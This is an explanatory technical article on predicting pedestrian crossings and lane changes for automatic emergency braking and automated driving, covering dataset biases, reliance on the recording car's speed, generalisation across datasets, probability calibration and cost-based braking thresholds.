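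An analysis of the PIE videos helps explain why it is hard to predict crossings far in advance. Other research has found that people turn their head and eyes in a new direction before their body, and that more than 90% of pedestrians look at an approaching car before they cross at a crossing without signals. The table shows what pedestrians in PIE were doing four seconds before the event. The last column estimates the chance that someone who behaves this way will cross, using Bayes' rule with a base rate of 27% crossers.

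| Four seconds before | Crossers | Non-crossers | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head turned to the road | 73% | 37% | 42% |
| Moving towards the road | 38% | 30% | 32% |
| Standing still | 34% | 64% | 16% |

About 27% of the pedestrians cross. Of those who cross, 73% turn their heads, compared with 37% of those who don't, so a pedestrian who turns their head has about a 42% chance of crossing (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.27)). Movement towards the road barely changes this estimate. Crossers and non-crossers only start to move differently in the last two seconds, so forecasts that rely on motion are much weaker further ahead than that.

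The pedestrian in the running example is standing still. If they are also looking at the road, and the two cues are independent, the estimated chance that they will cross is 28%, almost the same as without either cue. This figure is rough because the cues are not independent: someone waiting for a gap both stands and looks. It still suggests that a person waiting attentively at the kerb is among the hardest to predict.

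GLANCE-LT is designed to use these cues by combining two predictors. The first, TrEP, is an existing network that uses the pedestrian's box and the car's speed. The second is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and outputs text. Its input is eight frames tiled into one picture, with a red box around the pedestrian, and a prompt listing seven cues to check, including gaze, waiting, traffic lights and other people crossing. GLANCE-LT then takes a weighted average of TrEP's score and the model's probability of answering "yes". At 4 s, the average had an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.62 for TrEP alone and 0.55 for the vision-language model alone.

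### The speed of the recording car

A human was driving in most of these recordings, and human drivers slow down for people they expect to cross. Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, found that most of the crossings in PIE happened while the car was stationary or moving slowly. A model they trained on the car's speed alone had an AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.74. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen crosser gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser, so 0.5 is chance level. Three of the five full networks they examined had lower published scores, though the test conditions may have differed.

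Azarmi and colleagues concluded that such a model learns the driver's behaviour rather than the pedestrian's. Their set-up makes this especially likely, because each case centres on a moment when the driver and the pedestrian are paying attention to each other, and the forecast reaches only half a second beyond it. By then the driver may already have reacted.

To test this, they took cases where someone crossed in front of a slowing car and gave the networks speeds from cars that were not slowing. AUC fell by 12.8%. They also selected cases where the car's speed or signal did not indicate that someone would cross. The table shows how often the five networks correctly predicted the crossing.

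| Situation | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The car is accelerating | 17 | 12–41% |
| The car has a green light and is turning | 28 | 21–46% |
| No junction or zebra crossing, and the car holds its speed | 8 | 25–38% |

The groups are small, so no single percentage is very reliable. But the networks failed on most cases in every group, while their published accuracies on PIE as a whole are 81% to 92%.

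A car's speed can reflect its driver's expectation that a pedestrian will cross, but it also influences the pedestrian. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) notes that pedestrians often take a car's slow approach as a sign that it will yield. Slowing therefore makes a crossing more likely, and a predictor that ignored it would lose useful evidence. The two effects are hard to separate in recordings of human drivers, because the driver slows for the pedestrian, who then crosses because the car has slowed.

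Newer networks still depend on the car's speed. When Landry and Akhloufi removed speed as an input to TrajFusionNet+, precision on PIE hardly changed, but recall fell from 88% to 76%, so the network missed twice as many pedestrians who crossed. On JAAD, which records speed only in broad categories such as "moving slow", F1 dropped by just 0.02. The vision-language model in GLANCE-LT also depends on speed. At 4 s, its AUC was 0.78 with all seven cues and 0.70 without speed. With speed alone, it scored 0.75 at 4 s and 0.87 at 2 s, and the 2 s score was slightly better than with all seven cues.

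Relying on the car's speed to predict crossings does the most harm in the situations automatic emergency braking exists for, such as when a driver has not seen a pedestrian. The driver keeps going at a steady speed, and the predictor treats that as evidence that nobody will cross. An automated driving system has a different problem because it sets its own speed. If it drives on because it predicts no crossing, its speed will seem to confirm that prediction.

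### Unfamiliar streets

Researchers usually train and test a network on the same dataset. Gesnouin and colleagues instead trained eleven networks on one dataset and tested them on another, leaving out the car's speed because the JAAD dataset has no measured speeds. Every network was less accurate when trained on the PIE dataset and tested on JAAD, or the reverse, and some did worse than random guesses based on the share of pedestrians who crossed. General video networks did about as well as those designed for pedestrians. Averaging the predictions of three copies of a network, each trained on a different dataset, gave AUCs between 0.50 and 0.78. Networks with equal scores also differed widely in how reliable their confidence estimates were.

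Those eleven networks date from 2022 or earlier, but two studies from 2026 had similar results. Landry and Akhloufi trained six networks on PIE and JAAD together, again without speed as an input, and tested them on each. TrajFusionNet+'s F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.77 on PIE and from 0.73 to 0.65 on the full JAAD. Removing speed alone had lowered these scores to 0.81 and 0.71, so the rest of the drop probably comes from using one set of weights for both datasets. An older network predicted that everyone in the full JAAD would cross, and was right 20% of the time. This test is milder than Gesnouin and colleagues' because the networks were trained on both kinds of street.

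Vinkestijn and You ran the stricter test, training on PIE only and testing on the JAAD behaviour subset, estimating the car's speed from the video. The figures are AUCs.

| Seconds ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP, on PIE | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| TrEP, on JAAD | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Vision-language model, on PIE | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Vision-language model, on JAAD | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

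At 3 and 4 s, TrEP does no better than chance on JAAD. The estimated speed is an unlikely cause, because TrEP scored equally well with it on PIE. Some of the drop may come from the pedestrians in the behaviour subset rather than the streets, since that subset is hard even for networks trained on it. The 4 s result is also based on 59 cases, about 20 of them crossers. There are more data at 1 and 2 s, and TrEP's score still drops by about 0.25 or more.

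A car maker can train on far more driving than these datasets contain, and more varied training data should reduce the drop in performance. But if a network learns from only a few hours of driving in one city, its score on that city's test set poorly predicts its performance in another.

### Vision-language models

The table also shows that the vision-language model keeps a small advantage on JAAD beyond 1 s. Such models were trained on far more varied images than PIE contains, which may help them on unfamiliar streets. On PIE, the model's AUCs are slightly below TrEP's, so it supplements the older network rather than replacing it.

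Vision-language models do poorly without extra training. Vinkestijn and You cite a study in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, did worse than specialised networks on the JAAD pedestrian dataset. One reason is that a distant pedestrian takes up only a tiny part of the image. GLANCE-LT shrinks each frame to 336 × 336 pixels, which can make a turned head impossible to see. Model size matters less, as replacing GLANCE-LT's vision-language model with one a quarter as large changed the combined F1 by no more than 0.02 for predictions 2 to 4 s ahead.

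*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests models on video from the pedestrian's own viewpoint, recorded as people walked among automated shuttles in virtual reality. From 2 s of video, the models had to predict whether the person would cross or yield in the next second. Without extra training, they were right 57% to 63% of the time, while always answering "yield" scored 57%. Training on the task raised two of them to 78% and 79%, compared with 73% for an ordinary network trained from the same videos. These scores are not directly comparable with those on PIE and JAAD, which use dashcam video.

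Asking a model to reason step by step did not improve its accuracy, and it raised the time per answer from about a third of a second to between 2.3 and 3.8 s, longer than the whole prediction horizon of the standard test. Even the specialised network TrajFusionNet+ needs 197 ms on a consumer graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 m. That excludes the time to find and track the pedestrian. The earlier version, TrajFusionNet, takes 12 ms and has nearly the same scores on PIE.

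### Drivers changing lane

Lane changes are easier to foresee than crossings. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) predicted whether a vehicle on a highway would change lane within the next few seconds. The inputs were the vehicle's speed and acceleration along and across the road, and the distances and relative speeds of nearby vehicles. The better of the paper's methods was right 99.5% of the time at a horizon of 1 s, 95.2% at 4 s and 89.2% at 6 s, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test at 4 s, with equal numbers of left changes, right changes and vehicles keeping their lane, it detected 94% of the left changes and 91% of the right ones.

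A pedestrian can go from standing to walking within a single step, whereas a vehicle changing lane first drifts sideways, which a tracker can measure. A lane-change rule that used only sideways speed did worse than every learned method only at horizons of 3 s or more.

The test is also easier than the pedestrian one. A prediction counts as correct if the lane change happens at any time within the horizon, so a 6 s forecast gets credit for changes already under way. When Kılınç and colleagues required a prediction of the correct side a set time before the vehicle crossed the line, the share of changes caught became very low at long lead times. Half of the test cases for the headline accuracies were lane changes, far more than in ordinary traffic, which keeps the share of false predictions low. The data also come from a drone above the road, which has a view of the surrounding vehicles that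 no car in the traffic has.

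## Can the stated probabilities be trusted?

The probabilities a network outputs can rarely be trusted without correction. In one comparison, two pedestrian predictors ranked people about equally well, but the gap between the predicted probabilities and what people did was seven times as large for one as for the other. Correcting the probabilities after training often removes much of the error, but only for streets and pedestrians like those in the data used to fit the correction.

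### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the pedestrians it gives a 20% chance of stepping out, about 20% should step out. Kılınç and colleagues write perfect calibration as P(s = 1 | p̂) = p̂, where p̂ is the stated probability and s is 1 if the event happens. The definition applies to groups of cases, so whether a single pedestrian steps out can't refute a forecast of 20%.

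Accuracy only counts whether a forecast falls on the right side of a cut-off, so with a 50% cut-off, forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. Conversely, a program that gave every pedestrian in the PIE dataset a 28% chance of crossing would be perfectly calibrated there, because 28% of them cross, but its forecasts would not show which pedestrians were more likely to cross.

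Developers have mostly worked on accuracy and ranking. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a 2025 survey, notes that calibration has received far less attention than other aspects of uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues do not require the confidence scores of their six predicted paths to add up to 1, arguing that a motion planner needs only the ranking. The ranking is enough for a planner that follows the most likely path, but a system that brakes above a fixed probability needs accurate probabilities. If the stated probability is 20% when the true one is 10%, the system will brake too readily.

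### Measuring the error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability and compares the average forecast in each bin with what happened:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |observed frequencyₘ − average forecastₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin. The table shows both calculations for 1,000 imaginary pedestrians at the kerb.

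| Stated chance of stepping out | People | Stepped out | Observed | Gap | Share of people × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 18 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 20% | 60 | 15 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 30 | 9 | 30% | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| 80% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.004 |

The last column adds up to a low ECE of 0.022, even though the predictor states twice the true risk in the cases it rates riskiest. Those cases give an MCE of 0.40 but barely affect the average because they make up 1% of the people. In the first row, the gap is only one percentage point, but the true risk is twice the stated one, and 18 of the 46 people who stepped out are in that row.

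A reliability diagram shows such errors by plotting the observed frequency in each bin against the stated probability. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal, but the points here start slightly above it and end far below. Uncorrected predictors are often too extreme in this way, according to *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), which estimates from camera images whether a vehicle will stay safe. Outcomes with a stated probability below 50% tend to happen more often than stated, and those above 50% less often.

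ECE also comes in two versions. The one in the table compares the stated chance of stepping out with how often people did. Many papers instead compare the network's confidence in its chosen answer, "cross" or "not cross", with how often that answer was right. Errors can cancel out in this second version. Suppose a predictor gives 100 people an 80% chance of crossing and 60 cross, and gives another 100 people a 20% chance and none cross. It overstates the chance by 20 points in both groups. But its confidence is 80% for all 200 answers and 160 of them are right, so the second version of ECE is zero.

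Ashayer and colleagues report both versions for their crossing predictor on the PSI 2.0 dataset, with an ECE of 0.311 for the chance of crossing and 0.037 for the chosen answer. The larger figure may be a mistake. On PSI 1.0, they report a corresponding ECE of 0.360 and a Brier score (the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome) of 0.093, but ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score, which here is 0.305. They may have compared the chance of crossing with the share of correct answers, which would penalise correct, confident forecasts that someone will not cross.

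### Measured calibration

Gesnouin and colleagues measured the chosen-answer version for their eleven crossing predictors, again averaging three copies of each. The table shows results for four of these predictors on the full JAAD dataset.

| Network | AUC | F1 | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| SPI-Net | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| ResNet | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
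| SFRNN | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

C3D and SPI-Net have nearly the same AUC, but SPI-Net's ECE is seven times as large. ResNet has a much lower ECE than SFRNN but a far larger error in its worst bin. This maximum error is a noisy measure because a bin with few forecasts can determine it, but it still matters because a car acts on individual forecasts, and some of them will eventually fall in that bin.

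Lane-change forecasts were better calibrated to begin with. Kılınç and colleagues found an ECE of 0.056 for their more accurate method, which uses decision trees, and 0.093 for the other. But when the decision-tree method gave a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, vehicles changed lane much more often than forecast. That range matters most for a protective system, because it is where a neighbouring car's next move is uncertain. The data came from highways in sunny, daytime conditions.

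A collision forecast combines many such probabilities, and Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, checked the combined result in simulated towns. Their software gives each detected road user i a probability eᵢ of really being there and six possible futures with weights wᵢₘ. The chance that a planned path stays clear of everyone is

P(clear) = Πᵢ [(1 − eᵢ) + eᵢ Σₘ wᵢₘ sᵢₘ]

where sᵢₘ is 1 if the path avoids future m of road user i and 0 if it does not. The predicted risk is 1 − P(clear). The team took 5,962 moments from simulated drives, tried 15 constant-speed paths at each, and counted how many would have hit another road user's recorded movement.

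The expected calibration error was about 0.01 for the weights of the six futures but about 0.07 for the collision risk. When the car also received detections from roadside sensors, paths with a predicted risk of 35% hit someone only 24% of the time. For a predicted risk of 65% the real share was 46%, and for 75% it was 57%.

Part of the overstatement probably comes from combining road users' risks as if they moved independently. Suppose two pedestrians each have a 27% chance of walking into the car's path. The formula gives a combined risk of 1 − 0.73² = 47%. But if they are walking together and will either both cross or both wait, the real risk is 27%.

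The errors at the bottom of the scale are more worrying because they understate the risk. When the car relied on its own sensors, 7.1% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero hit someone. Roadside detections cut this to 2.9%, so more than half of these hits involved road users whom the car's own sensors had missed or located poorly. In a related test, 1.8% still hit someone when the road users' actual movements replaced the forecasts, so most of the remaining hits came from errors in detection rather than forecasting.

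Some of these hits would not happen in traffic, where a driver or pedestrian might react and a car would keep updating its plan. When Li and colleagues ran the whole system in simulated traffic, it collided with other road users 31 times, and the predicted risk was above zero at some point in the three seconds before each collision. In another set of staged scenarios, they hid all pedestrians from the car's own sensors, so only roadside sensors could detect them, and the predicted risk stayed at zero before 5 of 19 collisions.

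### Why the probabilities drift

Trajectory predictors lose calibration partly because of winner-take-all training, which corrects only the guess closest to the recorded path. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, show that this amounts to K-means clustering, which assigns each data point wholly to its nearest centre. If there are more centres than real groups, K-means splits a real group.

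Suppose that out of 100 similar pedestrians, 80 continue along the pavement and 20 cross the road. A network uses five of its predicted paths for slightly different ways of continuing and one for crossing. Each pavement path is the closest match for about 16 pedestrians and the crossing path for 20, so the network learns to score each pavement path at 16% and crossing at 20%. Each score is right for its own path, but the highest score goes to crossing, which only a fifth of the pedestrians do. Tiny differences in movement can also decide which pavement path is the closest match, so the scores of those paths fluctuate.

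Wu and colleagues offer two fixes that need no retraining. One merges neighbouring paths and adds their scores, which in this example restores 80% and 20%. The other recalculates the scores by letting each recorded path count partly towards several nearby predicted paths. They report better ranking and lower displacement error on several networks, but these results don't establish that the new scores match observed frequencies.

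Crossing predictors can overstate the chance that a pedestrian will cross because of how they are trained. In most datasets, far fewer people cross than don't, so researchers often give crossers more weight in training to stop the network from ignoring them. Gesnouin and colleagues set the weights inversely proportional to each class's share. In the full JAAD dataset, where 19% cross, a crosser then counts 81/19 = 4.3 times as much as a non-crosser. A network that learned this perfectly would multiply the odds of crossing by 4.3. If a pedestrian's real chance of crossing were 20%, the odds would rise from 0.25 to 1.07, giving a stated probability of 52%.

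Anyone who knows the weights can undo their effect, but the share of pedestrians who cross would still differ between the dataset and the street. The lane-change results have the same problem, because their test set contains far more lane changes than ordinary traffic. Suppose half the test cases are lane changes, but only one vehicle in 20 on the road makes one. If nothing else differs, an 80% forecast that was correct in the test would correspond to a probability of about 17% on the road.

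Small datasets add to the error, because a large network can memorise its training cases and become too confident. For a video network called I3D, Gesnouin and colleagues found an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.166 when it was trained from random starting values, and 0.074 when it was first trained on a large collection of sports videos. Conditions missing from the training data also add to the error. The PIE dataset contains only clear weather, and Takken and You (2026) point out in *NightSteps* that crossing predictors have learned mostly from daytime footage, so little is known about how well they work at night.

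### Corrections and their limits

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. It takes the network's raw output ℓ, which is the logarithm of the odds, and divides it by a constant τ before converting it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−ℓ/τ))

Engineers choose τ using a separate set of labelled cases. With τ = 2, the formula takes the square root of the odds. A forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A forecast of 1% becomes 9%, and a forecast of 50% doesn't change.

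On PSI 2.0, the correction lowered the log loss of Ashayer and colleagues' network from 0.753 to 0.562. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Predicting a 60% chance of crossing for everyone would score about 0.67, so the uncorrected probabilities were worse than a constant guess, even though the network's answers were right 73% of the time. On PSI 1.0, the correction made the log loss slightly worse.

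Temperature scaling has only one parameter, τ, so it can only pull all the forecasts towards 50% or push them away from it. Because it never moves a forecast across 50%, it cannot turn the 80% in the table of 1,000 pedestrians into the observed 40%, or undo class weighting that has raised 20% to 52%. Beta calibration uses three parameters and can shift forecasts as well as stretch them. Isotonic regression is more flexible still, because it can fit any curve that never decreases. It would map 80% to 40%, 50% to 30% and so on. In the lane-change study, isotonic regression did best of the three methods tested, lowering ECE from 0.056 to 0.022 and from 0.093 to 0.036 while changing accuracy by less than one point.

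Isotonic regression needs plenty of data throughout the range, though, and high-risk cases are scarce. Only ten people in the table had a forecast of 80%. Four of them stepped out, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

Corrections also assume that future data will resemble the data used to fit them. Gesnouin and colleagues compared several methods on I3D, first training and testing on the same dataset and then averaging three copies trained on different datasets. The second test approximates unfamiliar conditions. The figures are ECEs averaged over three test sets.

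| Method | Same dataset | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.042 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.056 | 0.078 |
| Bayesian last layer | 0.070 | 0.042 |

Temperature scaling was the best method on familiar data and the worst of these four with mixed training. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with random parts switched off and averages the answers. A Bayesian last layer replaces the fixed weights in the network's final step with probability distributions. It did best with mixed training, but that result comes from one network on small datasets. The test was mild because one of the three copies had trained on the dataset being tested. Averaging several networks also changes calibration by itself. The version of I3D that started from random values had a lower ECE with mixed training (0.096) than on its own dataset (0.166).

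Running several networks, or one network several times, takes time that a braking car may not have. Evidential networks estimate their uncertainty in a single run. *TrEP* (Zhang, Tian and Ding, 2023), the crossing predictor that GLANCE-LT builds on, outputs an amount of evidence that a pedestrian will cross and an amount that they won't. Adding 1 to each gives α₁ and α₂, whose sum is S. The probability of crossing is α₁/S, and the uncertainty is 2/S. With no evidence either way, the probability is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. With 8 units on each side, the probability is still 50%, but the uncertainty is 2/18 = 0.11. In the first case, the pedestrian resembles nothing the network has learned about, while in the second, the pedestrian is of a familiar kind that is equally likely to cross or not.

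Zhang and colleagues found that TrEP was consistently more accurate in cases with lower uncertainty, so discarding the uncertain cases raised its score. But a car must still respond to pedestrians in those cases, and TrEP's forecasts were poor on unfamiliar streets. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to predicted paths and their scores. It separates uncertainty that more data could reduce from randomness that no data would remove, but it also cites evidence that networks' estimates of the two tend to rise and fall together.

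Another approach is to choose a training objective that rewards calibration from the start. *DD-MDN* (2026), a predictor of human movement, minimises the log loss of its whole predicted distribution. If an event happens with frequency q and the forecast is p, the average log loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q, so training penalises exaggerated probabilities. But this holds for frequencies in the training data, and applies to a real street only to the extent that the street resembles that data.

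A system can also check whether an input looks unfamiliar. Ashayer and colleagues calculated the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the training cases in the network's internal representation, allowing for their spread in each direction. The distance separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUC of 0.77 on PSI 1.0 and 0.66 on PSI 2.0. Dropping the most unusual fifth of cases raised accuracy from 89% to 94% on PSI 1.0 and from 71% to 75% on PSI 2.0, where a quarter of the remaining predictions were still wrong.

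Unfamiliar scenes are not always dangerous, either. A scene with a woman on a zebra crossing in front of a stopped car had a distance of 11, and a crowded scene had a distance of 2,330. The crowded scene lacked the written description from annotators that the network normally uses, which may account for much of its distance.

### Calibrated on average, wrong for some

A predictor can be right on average but wrong for every group included in that average. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 pedestrians a 10% chance of stepping out, and 100 do, so it is perfectly calibrated at 10%. If 72 of the 900 adults and 28 of the 100 children step out, the actual rates are 8% for adults and 28% for children.

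Temperature scaling and isotonic regression cannot repair this, because they use only the score, and everyone here has the same score. The predictor needs an input that distinguishes the groups, or engineers have to fit a separate correction for each group.

Gesnouin and colleagues' results include a comparison of this kind, although the groups differ in where people stand rather than who they are. The averaged C3D network had an ECE of 0.03 on the full JAAD dataset but 0.08 on the behaviour subset, so the good overall figure hides worse calibration for the people near the road, who matter most to a car. SPI-Net showed the reverse, with 0.22 overall and 0.07 on the subset.

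There are reasons to expect similar gaps between kinds of people. Many crossing predictors use the positions of a pedestrian's joints, but someone in a wheelchair starts moving without taking a step. Parked cars hide children more easily than adults, and CoSel's false zeros came largely from road users whom the car had not detected properly. At night, a turned head is harder to see. Predictions at night can at least be tested with the NightSteps dataset, which contains labelled dashcam footage from six cities. Takken and You compared crossing predictions from Gemini, ChatGPT and human viewers with these labels, which tests whether the answers are right but not whether stated probabilities are accurate.

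To check with 95% confidence that a stated 10% is within two percentage points of the true rate for one group, engineers need about 860 people from that group who all received roughly that forecast. PIE has 1,842 labelled pedestrians in total.

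## At what probability should the system step in?

A protective system should intervene when the harm it can expect to prevent outweighs the harm it can expect to cause by intervening needlessly. If hitting a pedestrian is 200 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, a car should brake at a probability of about 0.5%. With a threshold that low, nearly all interventions will be false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harms are, which people dispute, and on who suffers them.

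### Weighing the two errors

Let p be the probability that the car will hit someone unless the system acts. C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, and C_M is the harm that acting would prevent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_M, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. The system should therefore brake when

p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_FA

which rearranges to

p > p* = C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

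This p* is the intervention threshold. If a needless emergency stop does 1 unit of harm and a collision does 200, p* is 1/201, or about 0.5%. Among 1,000 people who each have a 0.5% chance of stepping out, about five will do so. Doing nothing causes 5 × 200 = 1,000 units of harm, and braking for everyone causes 995, one for each needless stop, so the two totals are almost equal.

*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) notes that with only two possible actions, the best rule is always to choose based on whether the forecast passes a threshold, which is set by how bad each kind of mistake would be. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so any threshold implies a particular ratio.

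| Threshold | Needless stops that one collision is worth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.5% | 199 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

A car that brakes only when a collision is more likely than not is treating a collision as no worse than a needless stop.

The formula applies when the car can only brake hard or do nothing. Suppose it can also slow gently, which prevents half the harm and carries a loss of 0.1 units if it proves needless. To minimize expected loss, the car should then slow gently at probabilities between about 0.1% and 0.9% and brake hard above that. The gentle option nearly doubles the threshold for hard braking, because braking hard now prevents only the half of the harm that slowing gently would not.

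### How much harm a collision does

In the running example, an unbraked car hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h, and the injury curve in *HABIT* puts the chance of a serious or worse injury at 70%. That figure is probably too high. HABIT attributes the curve to a 2017 report that Yanagisawa and colleagues wrote for the U.S. Department of Transportation, but the formula there has different coefficients, and its variable is not a speed in metres per second. It is the number of a speed band, each 5 mph wide. A speed of 50 km/h (31 mph) falls in the seventh band, which gives

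1 / (1 + exp(0.57 × (8.71 − 7))) = 27%

That figure has a weakness of its own, because about 80% of the crash records behind it lacked a travel speed. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, used 202 crashes for which investigators had estimated the impact speed, and weighted them to match national injury statistics. For the average pedestrian and vehicle in their sample, the chance of a serious or worse injury at v km/h is

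1 / (1 + exp(0.460 − 0.091 × (v − 42.8)))

| Speed at impact | HABIT | Department of Transportation | Monfort and Mueller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h (never brakes) | 70% | 27% | 55% |
| 43 km/h (0.5 s after the step) | 58% | 18% | 40% |
| 32 km/h (0.2 s after the step) | 35% | 6% | 19% |
| 21 km/h (at the instant of the step) | 19% | 4% | 8% |

Braking 0.2 s after the step removes about two-thirds of the risk on Monfort and Mueller's curve, compared with half on HABIT's. Monfort and Mueller's curve is the best of the three for current American vehicles, but it leaves out anyone under 16, so it does not cover the children whom parked cars are most likely to hide.

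If C_M is proportional to this risk and equals 200 units at 50 km/h, the threshold depends on the speed of the car.

| Speed at impact | Chance of serious injury | C_M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 7% | 27 | 3.6% |
| 30 km/h | 16% | 60 | 1.6% |
| 40 km/h | 33% | 120 | 0.8% |
| 50 km/h | 55% | 200 | 0.5% |
| 60 km/h | 75% | 274 | 0.4% |

These thresholds assume that braking prevents the collision. If braking only lowers the impact speed, C_M is the difference between two points on the curve, so the threshold rises as time runs out.

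The right threshold also depends on the vehicle's shape. The front edge of the hood is 109 cm high on the median pickup truck in the sample and 75 cm high on the median car. At 50 km/h, Monfort and Mueller's full formula gives an 81% chance of serious injury for the pickup and 41% for the car. With the same costs, the pickup should brake at a probability of 0.34% and the car at 0.66%. If a manufacturer uses one threshold for its whole range, either its pickups will brake too late or its cars will brake too readily.

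### Rare events and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how well a detector separates two kinds of case whose scores overlap, such as people who will step out and people who will not. It uses the hit rate H, which is another name for recall, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless cases that the system flags. If both sets of scores form bell curves of equal width, the distance between them in standard deviations is

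d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Ashayer and colleagues' crossing predictor caught 81% of crossers on the PSI 2.0 dataset and wrongly flagged 39% of the others, which gives a d′ of about 1.16. A d′ of zero would mean that it could not tell them apart.

About 60% of the people in PSI 2.0 cross. Suppose the same network makes predictions for 10,000 pedestrians on a street where 1 in 100 steps out, and the car would hit everyone who does.

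| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Will step out (100) | 81 | 19 |
| Will not (9,900) | 3,861 | 6,039 |

Only 81 of the 3,942 alarms are right, or about 2%. The network's hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same as before. The share of correct alarms fell from 76% to 2% only because the event is rarer. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same point about collision warnings for drivers. Collisions are so rare that even when a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate sounds, the probability of a collision can be quite low.

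With costs of 1 and 200, though, the car should still brake for everyone the network flags, because their 2% chance of stepping out is four times the threshold. The people it does not flag have a 0.3% chance, which is below the threshold. The table shows the total cost per 10,000 pedestrians at other base rates.

| Base rate | Alarms that are right | Never brake | Brake when flagged | Always brake |
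|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 200,000 | 41,510 | 9,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 20,000 | 7,661 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2,000 | 4,276 | 9,990 |

Braking according to the network's answers works better than braking for everyone or for no one only when the base rate is between about 0.24% and 1.6%. On a more dangerous street the car should brake for everyone, and on a safer one it should ignore the network's warnings.

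Moving the cut-off helps somewhat. The best rule is to flag a pedestrian when their score is at least

((1 − π) / π) × (C_FA / C_M)

times as likely to come from someone who will step out as from someone who will not, where π is the base rate. This multiple is about 0.5 when π is 1% and 5 when π is 0.1%. With a d′ of 1.16 and a base rate of 0.1%, the best cut-off flags 2.5% of harmless pedestrians and catches only 21% of those who step out. It costs 1,828 units, 9% less than never braking. For half of its alarms to be right at that base rate while it still caught 81%, the network would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.08% of harmless pedestrians, almost 500 times fewer than it does.

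The threshold p* stays at 0.5% throughout, because the base rate affects the probability but not the costs. The network's output probabilities, however, suit a dataset where 60% of people cross. On a street where 1% cross, an output of 50% corrects to 0.7%, so a cut-off near 50% happens to fit costs of 1 for a false alarm and 200 for a miss. Where 0.1% cross, the right cut-off is 88%. Ashayer and colleagues chose their cut-off mainly to maximise F1, which counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

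The true base rate is probably far below 0.1%. According to the Department of Transportation report, light vehicles struck pedestrians in about 63,000 crashes a year in 2011 and 2012. The country has well over 200 million light vehicles, so that is less than one crash a year for every 3,000 of them. If each vehicle passed 1,000 pedestrians a year, there would be about one crash for every three million pedestrians passed. This leaves out most of the people who stepped out, because human drivers braked for them, so an automated driving system faces a higher rate, and AEB faces a rate close to this one.

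Jones points out in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an early alert can be unnecessary even when the sensors are right, because the hazard may go away by itself. For example, a pedestrian may start walking and then stop at the edge of the lane.

### What wrong probabilities cost

Suppose there are 6,000 pedestrians in six groups of 1,000. The true chance that a pedestrian in each group will step into the road is shown below. Three systems brake when their estimate of that chance is above 0.5%. The first system's estimates are correct, the second's are double the true probabilities, and the third's are half.

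| True chance | Cost of not braking | Cost of braking | True | Double | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 400 | 998 | – | – | – |
| 0.3% | 600 | 997 | – | Brakes | – |
| 0.4% | 800 | 996 | – | Brakes | – |
| 0.6% | 1,200 | 994 | Brakes | Brakes | – |
| 0.8% | 1,600 | 992 | Brakes | Brakes | – |
| 1.5% | 3,000 | 985 | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Total | 7,600 | 5,962 | 4,771 | 5,364 | 5,585 |

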